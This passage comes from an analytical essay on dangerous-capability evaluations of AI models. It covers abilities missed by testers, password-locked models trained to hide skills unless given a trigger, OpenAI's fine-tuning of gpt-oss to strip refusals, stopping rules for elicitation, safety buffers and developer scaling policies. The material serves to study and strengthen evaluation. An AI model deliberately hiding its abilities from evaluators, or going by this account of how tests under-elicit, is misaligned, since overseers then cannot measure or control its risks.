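Step-by-step prompting had the same pattern, since it hurt small models and helped large ones, so two of the three best-measured missed abilities also depended on having a more capable model. The exception was InterCode-CTF, where Turtayev and colleagues' best agent solved 81 tasks with GPT-4o and 71 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A stronger model, o1-preview, did the planning in both versions, but the scaffold evidently mattered more than the choice between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

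Missed abilities are also easier for outsiders to find, because anyone with access to a released model can try a new prompt. Davidson and colleagues warn that such improvements may be hard to govern because a wide range of people can make them. To find an ability that appears with scale, researchers need models of several sizes or access to one that isn't public yet. Outsiders found all five of the missed abilities that clearly came to light after release.

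Developers catch many jumps before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI did with Astra, so these don't count as after-release surprises. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview after only a brief check, its exploits might now be the most serious surprise found after release. Companies may also have found jumps in models that they never announced.

The result also depends on what counts as one case. The BIG-Bench row covers dozens of tasks, and counting each one separately would put new abilities far ahead. Counting each of the eight problem sets on which step-by-step prompting helped would add seven cases of missed abilities. GPT-3 accounts for three rows.

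Most of the missed abilities also wouldn't count as capability surprises under a strict definition, which requires a test that informed the release. These accounts include no release test for website writing, chess or word problems. Meta published a safety test of GPT-4 Turbo, but the decision to release that model wasn't Meta's. GPT-4o is the closest match, since Turtayev and colleagues list OpenAI's system card for it among the work suggesting that leading models were poor at hacking.

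| Cases counted | Missed | New | Unsorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thirteen | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Found after release | 5 or 6 | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| Hacking and code-breaking | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Contradicted the developer's own published account | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Known victims | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Missed abilities still outnumber abilities that appear with scale in most of these counts, but the count closest to a release decision contains only one case, which is too few to estimate how often release tests go wrong.

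An estimate would also need to count failed attempts to get more out of a model. People are more likely to write up a prompt that doubles a score than one that does nothing. METR found no clear gain from better scaffolds in its 2024 experiment with GPT-4 or in its later check of commercial coding agents, and neither result appears in a list of surprises. A fairer method would be to take a sample of released models, give each the same extra elicitation effort, and record how many gained a dangerous ability.

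The best-measured missed abilities also come from models released between 2022 and 2024, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length and work as agents. That training now elicits some abilities before release, so similar gains from a simple prompt should be rarer. But people have had less time to explore 2026 models, and the AES attack suggests that persistence can still matter a good deal.

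### Harm and forecasts

The number of surprises is a poor measure of the harm they could do. GPT-3's ability to make websites posed no threat, nor did a chess program weaker than the free ones. InterCode-CTF is a high-school-level test, and Glazunov and Brand thought that language models still needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully help professional security researchers. Mythos Preview had far more potential for harm than any of these. The espionage campaign is the only case with known victims, and it probably combined a better model with a better scaffold.

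Abilities that appeared with scale have surprised forecasters in four cases, and missed abilities have done so in one. The missed ability came to light through step-by-step prompting, which overturned predictions as well as test scores. Kojima and colleagues note that language models typically improved little with size on coin flips and similar puzzles, so anyone extending that trend would have been wrong about the large models already in use. The four-to-one count is weak evidence because two of the four cases come from GPT-3 and much of a third comes from how BIG-Bench was scored. Only the Mythos Preview case has a measured forecasting error, and Epoch AI's estimate of it, about 7 months, was very uncertain.

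## How can testers know that they have drawn out what a model can do?

Testers usually discover an elicitation gap only when somebody else gets a better score with the same model, as Project Zero did with GPT-4 Turbo. To check their methods before a release, they need a model whose true ability they already know. Researchers can make one by training a capable model to hide what it can do.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

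Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. For programming, they worked in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to write programs as well as it could.
2. They fine-tuned a much weaker model, with 1 billion parameters, to imitate the stronger one. It made serious attempts but usually failed.
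3. They trained a copy of the larger model on both sets of answers. It learned to give strong answers when the password stood before and after the problem, and weak ones when the password was missing or wrong.
4. They tried to recover the strong answers without using the password.

The score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover. The researchers did the same for mathematics problems, explanations of bugs in programs, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

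Fine-tuning on good answers worked best. On tasks that require a long answer, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred. The researchers suggest this is because a whole program gives the model more information than the letter of a correct option, and is harder to memorise.

The examples had to be good. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outscored Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own score with the password, however many examples they used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, because it was fine-tuned on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

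The researchers tried several kinds of reinforcement learning, which testers can use when they have no good examples but can recognise a correct answer. In one, the model attempted 640 problems per round and then trained on the best 64 answers. This recovered most of the ability at programming and at explaining faults, but it did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated the 1-billion-parameter model, which hardly ever solved a problem. A model that succeeds once in 10 attempts produces about 64 correct answers in a round, but one that succeeds once in 1,000 has a 53% chance of producing none, which leaves nothing to reward. Fine-tuning on a few mediocre examples first often helped.

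These experiments did not compare fine-tuning and prompting fairly. On MMLU, the researchers had trained the locked model to answer badly even when the prompt included a correctly answered question. But they made no special effort to protect any of the models against jailbreaks, and they consider the models a poor test of prompting methods. Fine-tuning also has a built-in advantage because it can weaken the rule that makes the model answer badly without the password, while a tester using prompts has to find text that works like the password.

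### Abilities that nobody hid

A password lock is a simple rule, and in the main experiments the researchers had added it shortly before they tried to remove it. It may therefore be easier to undo than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks when the researchers fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own poor answers, which supports this suspicion and suggests that almost any further training weakens the lock a little. This effect was too small to explain the main results.

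They also trained very small models that had the lock from the start, on a toy task of applying a chain of simple functions to four digits. These models needed two to four times as many examples as models locked afterwards, but the total was still small.

A bigger difference is that the researchers had first trained the strong version to be good at the same task they later tested, so its good answers were probably easy to elicit. An ability that a model picked up incidentally in pretraining may take many more examples to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about a model that deliberately underperforms.

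The method also covers only abilities that some prompt could reveal, so testers can't use it to find out that they have left out a tool, such as the debugger in Project Zero's scaffold.

A password-locked model is most useful for exposing bad elicitation. If a team can't recover an ability it knows is there, it has little reason to trust its procedure on a model whose abilities it doesn't know. Recovering the ability is weaker evidence that the procedure works, since abilities that weren't locked on purpose may be harder to draw out. METR (2024) suggested this kind of check in its guidelines for elicitation.

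### Matching the likely attackers

To show that they have found whatever attackers could find, testers can argue that nobody likely to misuse the model would get more out of it than they did. The argument needs three premises:

1. The testers know who is likely to misuse the model, and what skills, money and access those people have.
2. The testers have at least as much of each, and they put in at least as much effort.
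3. The model, and the tools and methods available for using it, stay as they were during the test.

If all three hold, the elicitation gap S(M, E₂) − S(M, E₁) is zero or negative, where E₁ is the testers' best method and E₂ is any method the attackers could use.

A hundred full-time specialists can plausibly outdo a few isolated criminals, but it is harder to argue that they can outdo a crowd, because luck counts as well as skill. Suppose each of 100 testers has a 1% chance of finding a certain trick. The team then has a 63% chance of finding it. If 10,000 amateurs each have only a 0.1% chance, at least one of them will almost certainly find it, and that person may publish it. Testers therefore have to compare themselves with everyone who might try, combined.

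The third premise eventually fails, because no company can match what the whole research community will invent over the next few years. But testers can read the same publications as attackers, so they can repeat the test whenever methods improve. Each result then only has to hold until the next test. This works if the developer can still restrict the model, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

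According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's AI code of practice already requires the companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to what potential misusers can do and how people will use the model. The code's examples include fine-tuning, scaffolds and changes to the amount of computation.

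AISI distinguishes potential misusers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. A biologist with a laptop may write excellent prompts and check the answers, but be unable to run a large team of AI agents. A criminal group with plenty of money may be able to run the agents but lack the skill to prompt them well or the knowledge to check their answers. A test that covers both has to combine their strengths. Testers would still learn little about what a foreign intelligence service could do, because it might have better engineers than they have.

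### From tasks people can grade to tasks they can't

Sometimes testers can't measure the ability they are worried about. For example, they can't safely find out whether a model's instructions for growing a dangerous virus would work. Instead, they can train the model on related tasks that they can grade, such as finding mistakes in harmless laboratory protocols, and then assume that it is also doing its best on the dangerous task.

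This second argument requires that whatever holds the model back on the dangerous task also holds it back on the training tasks. The grading must be good enough to give the resulting weaker answers a lower mark, and the training must remove the problem in a way that carries over to the dangerous task. Here too, the conditions of use must stay the same. If customers later give the model month-long projects, a result from one-hour tasks may no longer apply.

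Password-locked models provide some evidence that improvements carry over. Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics recovered the hidden ability in the other areas just as well as training on all of them. Training on programming examples also helped unlock mathematics, and vice versa. This happened even when Greenblatt and colleagues had given each subject its own password, although on MMLU the results varied between subjects. But the same training procedure had created all the locks, whereas two abilities in an ordinary model could be hidden for unrelated reasons.

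Small sets of tasks are a particular weakness. If testers have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five and test it on the other five, a test task may involve an obstacle that none of the training tasks had. A larger set would help, but good tasks are expensive to make.

The grading can also fail when the model is better than the people who supply the examples. A model trained to imitate experts may learn to work only at their level, much as the locked models did with answers from Llama 7B. Its best approach may be one that no person would choose, such as trying hundreds of variations and keeping the one that works. A model can discover such approaches through reinforcement learning, but only if it happens to try them often enough for the training to reward them.

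### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Attackers can fine-tune such models, so testing only the released versions would have revealed little about the danger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might.

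OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good systems for reinforcement learning, relevant training data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker could do a lot of extra post-training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI then used its own most effective training methods.

The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while keeping its general abilities intact. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialised data, including laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find.

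They used o3 as the main comparison because OpenAI had already judged it to be below the High level of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Area | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on the other three | Passed the expert baseline on long written answers, but not on finding errors in protocols |
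| Biology, four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking, capture-the-flag exercises | Worse | Little or no better than before the fine-tuning |
| Hacking, simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | – |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped with hacking, where the original model had never refused and the fine-tuned one seldom used the browser. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on successful solutions from another model, and a scaffold that chose among several actions at each step. None of these extra methods added more than four percentage points. They estimated from the trend in repeated attempts that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make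 that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but so many failures might expose the attacker on a live system.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either area. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the other models for the comparison, so it probably underestimated what they could do.

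This test was much more demanding than asking the released model dangerous questions. Its result is still an estimate, and Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why it could be too low. Their training dataset was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple. They had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data, and an attacker might get a more capable model by putting it back.

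The hacking result depends on the assumption that gpt-oss had little room left to improve its general skills as an agent, and that assumption now looks weaker. Most of the model's failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up too early. Training on hacking did little to fix these, which didn't surprise the researchers because the model had already been trained extensively as an agent. But better general training might have fixed them, as Cognition's later gains with Kimi K3 suggest. Kimi K3 is a different and much larger model, so this doesn't show that gpt-oss had the same room to improve.

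OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise the method while they could still influence it. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, including six it considered urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight, including five of the urgent ones. In the sixth urgent one, METR asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasons behind them.

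Without knowing the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to them. The test of finding errors in protocols mattered a great deal because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not passed the expert baseline. METR therefore asked for extra checks of the test and for training data more similar to it. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected it and ran the models again.

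The review also considered only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and a nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI a say over what METR published. The review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. An attacker with far fewer resources could download them, so the original estimate of what such a person can do would no longer hold.

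### When to stop improving the method

Testers could always try one more prompt. The guidelines that METR published in 2024 offer a rule for stopping, based on why the model fails. METR divides failures into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The model refuses, for example, or a bug cuts off its instructions.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea.
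- **Trade-offs** have a fix that could cause trouble elsewhere. A model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but do badly on other tasks if it checks less.

Testers first work on a set of practice tasks. They fix every spurious failure and try to remove the others by training the model or improving the scaffold. They can stop once they have dealt with all the major causes of failure, or with the five most important if new ones keep appearing. Then they run the model on a separate set of tasks. If a spurious failure turns up, they can fix it and run the task again, or count the task as a success.

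Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 final tasks. It refuses four of the others, and a faulty tool ruins its attempts at six more. Counting those ten as successes raises the score from 60% to 80%. The model might have failed some of them anyway, but an overestimate is the safer mistake when the score is used to decide whether the model needs safeguards.

Afterwards, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR recommends that another team later try to prove them wrong, which would give outsiders a record of how often such declarations are right. When METR published these rules, it called them informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation under them.

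### When a larger token budget stops helping

Testers also have to decide how long each attempt may run. One rule is to raise the token budget until the score stops improving. McFadyen and colleagues turned this into a number by comparing the score at the largest budget, B, with the score at half that budget:

g = (score at B − score at B/2) / log₁₀ 2

The measure g is the number of percentage points a score would gain from a tenfold increase in tokens if it kept rising at its latest rate. A curve was treated as nearly flat when g was below 1. If a score rises from 60% at 5 million tokens to 61% at 10 million, g is the 1-point gain divided by 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2, because the tokens doubled). This gives about 3.3, which is above 1, so the testers should continue with more tokens.

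The rule needs a lot of data because a g of 1 corresponds to a gain of only 0.3 points from the last doubling. On SWE-Bench Pro, each model made 500 attempts under each kind of feedback, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 0.2 points and leaves the curve "flat", while a second makes it "rising". On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts, one late success raises g to about 5.5. Testers therefore can't tell from a result near the threshold whether the budget was large enough.

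By this measure, all ten models that took AISI's capture-the-flag tests were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the 32-step network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, the oldest (Claude Sonnet 4.5) probably because it could get no further, and the newest (Mythos Preview) probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

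A curve can also flatten because the tasks are easy. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated different token limits for two models. On InterCode, the high-school-level hacking test, progress slowed markedly after 150,000 tokens, and the vast majority of successes took fewer than 2.5 million. On a harder test, the success rate had barely reached 5% by 150,000 tokens, so a budget chosen from the InterCode results would have been far too small.

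The test setup can produce a flat curve too. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, a second model ended an attempt once the first had given much the same answer three times in a row. When models received no feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, this rule ended 92% of attempts, and only 8% used up their tokens. The flat curve there shows that the models had stopped trying anything new, but a scaffold that forced them to try something different might still have succeeded. Limits on time or on the number of actions can also flatten the curve.

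### Cost per success

AISI describes another way to choose a budget, which the security company Irregular proposed. Testers divide the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. With a very small budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. A larger budget brings the figure down, until most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the budget at which the cost per success is lowest. These figures are invented:

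| Token budget | Success rate | Average cost of an attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2% | $0.80 | $40 |
| 10 million | 15% | $3 | $20 |
| 50 million | 30% | $9 | $30 |

The cost per success is lowest at 10 million tokens, but the success rate rises from 15% to 30% at 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would underestimate what the model can do.

Whether this matters depends on why the shorter attempts fail. If they fail by bad luck, an attacker could spend $9 on three attempts of 10 million tokens and succeed 1 − 0.85³ = 39% of the time, which is better than one long attempt. But if a task takes more than 10 million tokens, as some of AISI's hacking tasks did, no number of short attempts will solve it. Either situation could produce the average in the table, so testers have to look at each task separately.

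Testers can therefore use cost per success to measure how cheaply someone could use an ability, but it is a poor guide to the ability's limits. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve, because its low end shows what people with little money could do and its high end shows what a wealthy group could do. They also think testers should give a model feedback on whether its answers are right mainly when a real user could check them, such as by running a program.

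If the curve is still rising when the testers run out of money, they can extend it to estimate the score at larger budgets. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the score. If a model gains 4 points per doubling, an attacker with eight times the testers' budget might get another 12 points from it. This assumes that the trend continues beyond the largest budget anyone has tried, so the testers should report the estimate separately from the score they measured.

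## Which safeguards suit which source of surprise?

Even a careful test covers only one model and the methods available at the time. Afterwards the developer trains a larger model, which may do things the old one couldn't, and other people find better ways to use the old model. These two changes call for different safeguards.

| Safeguard | Against abilities that appear with scale | Against missed abilities |
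|---|---|---|
| Tests whenever training compute grows by a set factor | Strong, if a suitable test exists | Weak, since the same poor method gives the same low score |
| Forecasts before a training run | Moderate, but poor if every earlier model scores at chance | Weak, unless they allow for better methods |
| Tests before staff use the model | Strong against harm inside the company | Only as good as the elicitation |
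| Slower scaling | Moderate | None for models that already exist |
| Stronger elicitation | Necessary for any test to count | Strong for known methods |
| Safety buffer | Moderate, if the ability grows gradually | Moderate, up to the size of the buffer |
| Repeat tests on a calendar | None, since the weights haven't changed | Strong for methods invented since the last test |
| Outside testers | Moderate, since they may test what the developer overlooked | Strong |
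| Monitoring of use | Late, but needs no test for the ability | Late, but needs no test for the ability |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best example of how the safeguards work, because its early versions had separate rules for larger models and for better methods.

### One trigger for scale and another for methods

In the policy's first version, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even if that point came during a training run. It also committed to testing every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

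Effective compute counts better training techniques as well as more computation. If a new technique gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles with the same number of chips. A run with 20 times the effective compute of the last tested model would trigger tests at 4 times and 16 times that model's level. If the company trained nothing new for a year, the compute trigger would not require any tests, but the calendar would still require four rounds.

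Tests during training can underestimate a model's abilities, because an unfinished model hasn't been through the post-training that improved GPT-4 so much in METR's experiment. Anthropic therefore committed to fine-tuning unfinished models before testing them.

The company also promised an internal forecast before each training run, including the chance that the model would need the next level of protection. The forecasts were meant to inform executives and the board, and did not bind anyone. Current forecasting can't justify much more than this advisory role. A forecast can give a developer a reason to start building safeguards early, but it can't show that a future model will be safe.

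Anthropic's rules called for slower scaling when a model got close to a threshold. Under the 2023 version, the company would pause training if a model came close to the next danger level before the matching protections were ready. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the May 2025 version let a designated officer limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase if a model was just below a threshold. With smaller steps, an ability is less likely to appear between one test and the next.

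### What went wrong in the first year

Anthropic (2026) includes an October 2024 review of how well the company had followed its own rules. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline because its teams wanted more time to improve their elicitation. Some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting or making several attempts and keeping the best. Researchers had published results on chain-of-thought prompting more than two years earlier. The company believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

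A member of Anthropic's team for stress-testing its safety work wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the model was far enough from the thresholds that it was unlikely to cross them even with better elicitation.

Both statements can be true. If an alarm is set at 50% and a model scores 10%, testers can miss 20 points without changing the decision. But this only works if they have a fair idea of how much ability they are missing and how far the model is from the alarm, and Anthropic's own estimates were only partly reassuring. In its report on Claude 3 Opus, earlier in 2024, its teams guessed how likely the model was to pass alarm levels after three more months of elicitation work and no further pretraining. They put the chance at 30% for autonomous replication, 30% for at least one of the alarm levels for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,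 and 5% for hacking.

The company had set these alarms below the levels it considered dangerous, so setting one off would not have meant the model was dangerous. The estimates were rough, partly because the company expected to change the alarms. They support the employee's view that the danger levels were some way off, but also suggest that better elicitation could have set off an alarm within months.

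Anthropic revised the policy that October. According to the changelog in the current version, Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because it had found that the shorter schedule pushed teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. It also dropped two fixed numbers, an elicitation budget of 1% of compute and a sixfold safety buffer. Instead, it required testers to match the effort they expected from attackers and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results.

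The May 2025 version explained what matching attackers meant. Testers had to use a model without safety training, assume that someone might steal the weights, and consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts a realistic attacker would have. They also had to allow for techniques that might become widely available in the following months. The company measured improvements in these techniques in calendar time because it had no better measure.

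Retesting on a fixed schedule is a crude substitute because a model's abilities can change between tests. Cognition took only eleven weeks to improve greatly on its first model based on Kimi K3. Tests every three months could have missed the change until after the new model was released, and so could a retesting rule based only on the compute used for the pretrained model. A developer could avoid some of these delays by also retesting whenever someone publishes a method that sharply raises scores on public tests.

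### How far below the danger level should the alarm be?

The compute-equivalent gain measures the benefit of better methods as extra training compute, so a developer can size a safety buffer in the same unit.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 units of effective compute with today's methods, and later methods may improve a model as much as 5 times the training compute would. A model trained with 20 units could then become dangerous without any further training, so the warning has to come at 20 units or below.

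That is enough only if the developer tests continuously. If it tests after every fourfold increase, a model could pass a test at just under 20 units and grow to nearly 80 before the next one. With later methods, it would then be equivalent to a model with nearly 400 units. The general formula is

A = D / (g × s)

where A is the alarm level, D is the danger level, g is the largest gain expected from later methods, and s is the growth in compute between tests. With g = 5 and s = 4, the alarm has to go off at 100/20 = 5 units.

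By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's original buffer was small. It was sixfold and had to cover a fourfold interval between tests, which left a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 for better methods. Davidson and colleagues had estimated that most of the enhancements they studied were worth more than a factor of 5. But Anthropic's testers were supposed to use the best known methods already, so the remaining factor had to cover only methods invented before the next quarterly test. The buffer was still enough only if each quarter's inventions were modest and elicitation was close to the best available. The company later found that elicitation in some of its tests had not met that standard.

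Larger buffers cause more false alarms. Suppose later methods turn out to add only a factor of 2. With continuous testing, the alarm could then have waited until 50 units, so going off at 20 was too early. To turn that into time, one can use an example from Anthropic's current policy, in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, going from 20 to 50 units takes about five months. The costs in this table are invented:

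| Response to the alarm | Cost per month | Cost of being five months early |
|---|---|---|
| Extra filters and security | $3 million | $15 million |
| Stopping training | $100 million | $500 million |

A large buffer is practical if the alarm triggers precautions that are easy to take, but hardly if it triggers a long pause. It therefore makes sense to use several alarms. The lowest would trigger more thorough tests, the next would trigger stronger safeguards, and only the highest would trigger a pause. Anthropic's 2023 rules had some of this flexibility. If an alarm went off before the protections were ready, the company would pause and investigate, and if it found that the test was too cautious, it would write a new one before resuming. However, a company under pressure might decide each time that its test was too cautious.

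Buffers also work badly for abilities that appear abruptly. To set an alarm at 20 units, testers have to know what a 20-unit model scores. Suppose the 20-unit model completes each step of a ten-step attack 60% of the time, and the 100-unit model does so 90% of the time. The smaller model then completes the whole attack 0.6% of the time, and the larger one 35%. A tester who runs the attack 20 times with the smaller model has an 89% chance of seeing no successes, so the alarm would very likely not go off. Scoring each step separately would solve the problem here, but only because the steps are known.

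Anthropic's 2024 review found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that current techniques could not confidently predict such a margin. The company considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but expected it might need quantitative predictions later.

### What version 3 kept and dropped

The February 2026 rewrite removed both triggers. In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, the fourfold rule, the six-month retest and the detailed elicitation requirements appear only in the change history. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also analyses the risks of a new public model separately if it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, it publishes an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model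 could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

| Rule | 2023 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Test at every 4× effective compute | Same | Separate analysis if "significantly more capable" |
| Better methods | Test every 3 months | Full test after 6 months | Report every 3–6 months |
| Elicitation | Close to the best known techniques | Match realistic attackers | "Significant effort" to investigate risks |
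| Buffer | 6× | Informal forecasts and headroom | No set size |

The policy therefore still sets a schedule, but for reports instead of tests. Each report must cover every publicly deployed model and include evidence about its capabilities, but the policy doesn't require new tests of older models. A new scaffold that made an existing public model much better at biology would not trigger a separate analysis, because the rule requiring one applies to newly deployed models. Each report describes the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so about seven months could pass before a new method appeared in one.

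The new version is better in some respects. The reports cover safeguards and capabilities, and they include some internal models. Updates during 2026 allowed the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside reviews, and made explicit that the company might pause development even when the policy did not require it. But an outside review is compulsory only if a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information, so a mistake about how useful a less capable model is for biological weapons would not require one.

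No schedule helps with an ability that is missing from the threat model. The thresholds in version 3.4 cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. Hacking has no separate threshold, even though Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview three months earlier because of its hacking ability.

Anthropic loosened its commitments because a company that paused alone might leave the lead to less careful competitors. GovAI thought being honest about such constraints was better than maintaining commitments the company wouldn't follow. But it noted that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

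### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading developers also began with fixed intervals and then moved away from them.

| Company | Original compute trigger | Original calendar trigger | Later approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4× (2023) | 3 months | Regular reports, plus analysis of much stronger models (2026) |
| OpenAI | 2× (2023) | None fixed | Tests before release and after major changes (2025) |
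| Google DeepMind | 6× (2024) | 3 months | An alert level that allows for the time until the next test (2025) |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is more specific about elicitation than Anthropic's current policy. Testers use the model's strongest settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best scaffolds available, and they treat the result as a lower bound. The framework also calls for new tests when the company changes how people can use an existing model, for example by allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights. This covers a common cause of missed abilities. For methods that outsiders invent, OpenAI commits to following developments and reassessing as needed, but sets no deadline.

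Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 has the clearest rule about buffers. The company sets an alert level meant to show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or lower the alert level. The buffer therefore depends on the interval between tests, as in the formula above. Under the framework's elicitation rule, which is looser than OpenAI's, testers should try to give the model suitable scaffolds and other aids.

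None of these rules specifies how much effort is enough. A fixed number can be wrong, as Anthropic's sixfold buffer probably was, but outsiders can check whether a company kept to it, which is hard to do with a rule to reassess "as needed".

### Waiting periods and delays

By late 2026, developers were paying more attention to what happens before release. OpenAI, for example, had introduced reviews before internal use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait could become longer.

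The wait is mainly meant to slow down AI's improvement of itself, but it also gives testers time to find a new ability before the model helps to build its successor. Two weeks is short for that, since the 2025 policy allowed about a month for a full round of testing. If testing took that long, a model could start contributing to its successor before the testers had finished. The wait also doesn't apply to other internal work, such as writing ordinary software.

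Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled both periods. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. Both estimates are very uncertain and assume that developers apply the wait throughout a period of rapid progress.

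Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had earlier paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents.

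A delay like this is a fairly weak safeguard against abilities that appear with scale. It gives the company more time to prepare tests and protections, but the next model will be just as large a step up when training begins. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between pretraining runs. Better security has a separate benefit because it makes the weights harder to steal, and thieves who had them could try new elicitation methods for as long as they liked.

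Pausing releases does more to prevent misuse by customers. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has stopped general releases of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. None of these delays addresses missed abilities in models that customers already have, and they help with missed abilities in a new model only if testers use the extra time to try more methods.

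### Outside evaluators and monitoring

Outsiders have found missed abilities after release, which is a good reason to give some of them access earlier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have roughly the access of an employee, and proposes that the law require them at every frontier company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced this access for six people from METR. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

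Embedded evaluators could have noticed in 2024 that some of Anthropic's tests lacked chain-of-thought prompting. They can also find out which checkpoint a published score came from, and whether staff are already using a model that nobody has fully tested. An outside reviewer who receives only a finished report would have trouble doing any of this.

Six people can't try everything that thousands of users will try, though, and they may share the company's assumptions about which methods are worth the effort. Giving early access to a wider group of trusted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, brings in more people with different ideas. Those users usually know less about how the developer ran its tests, so the two arrangements work best together.

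Monitoring how a model is used can catch what all these people miss. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign this way. The company had to recognise suspicious activity, but it didn't need to have predicted the attackers' scaffold. However, the attackers had already got into several organisations by the time it stopped them. Monitoring also covers only models that run on a developer's own service or a partner's, so a developer that plans to publish a model's weights can't count on it, and has to put more effort into elicitation and leave a larger buffer before release.

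## What can be done when an ability is discovered after release?

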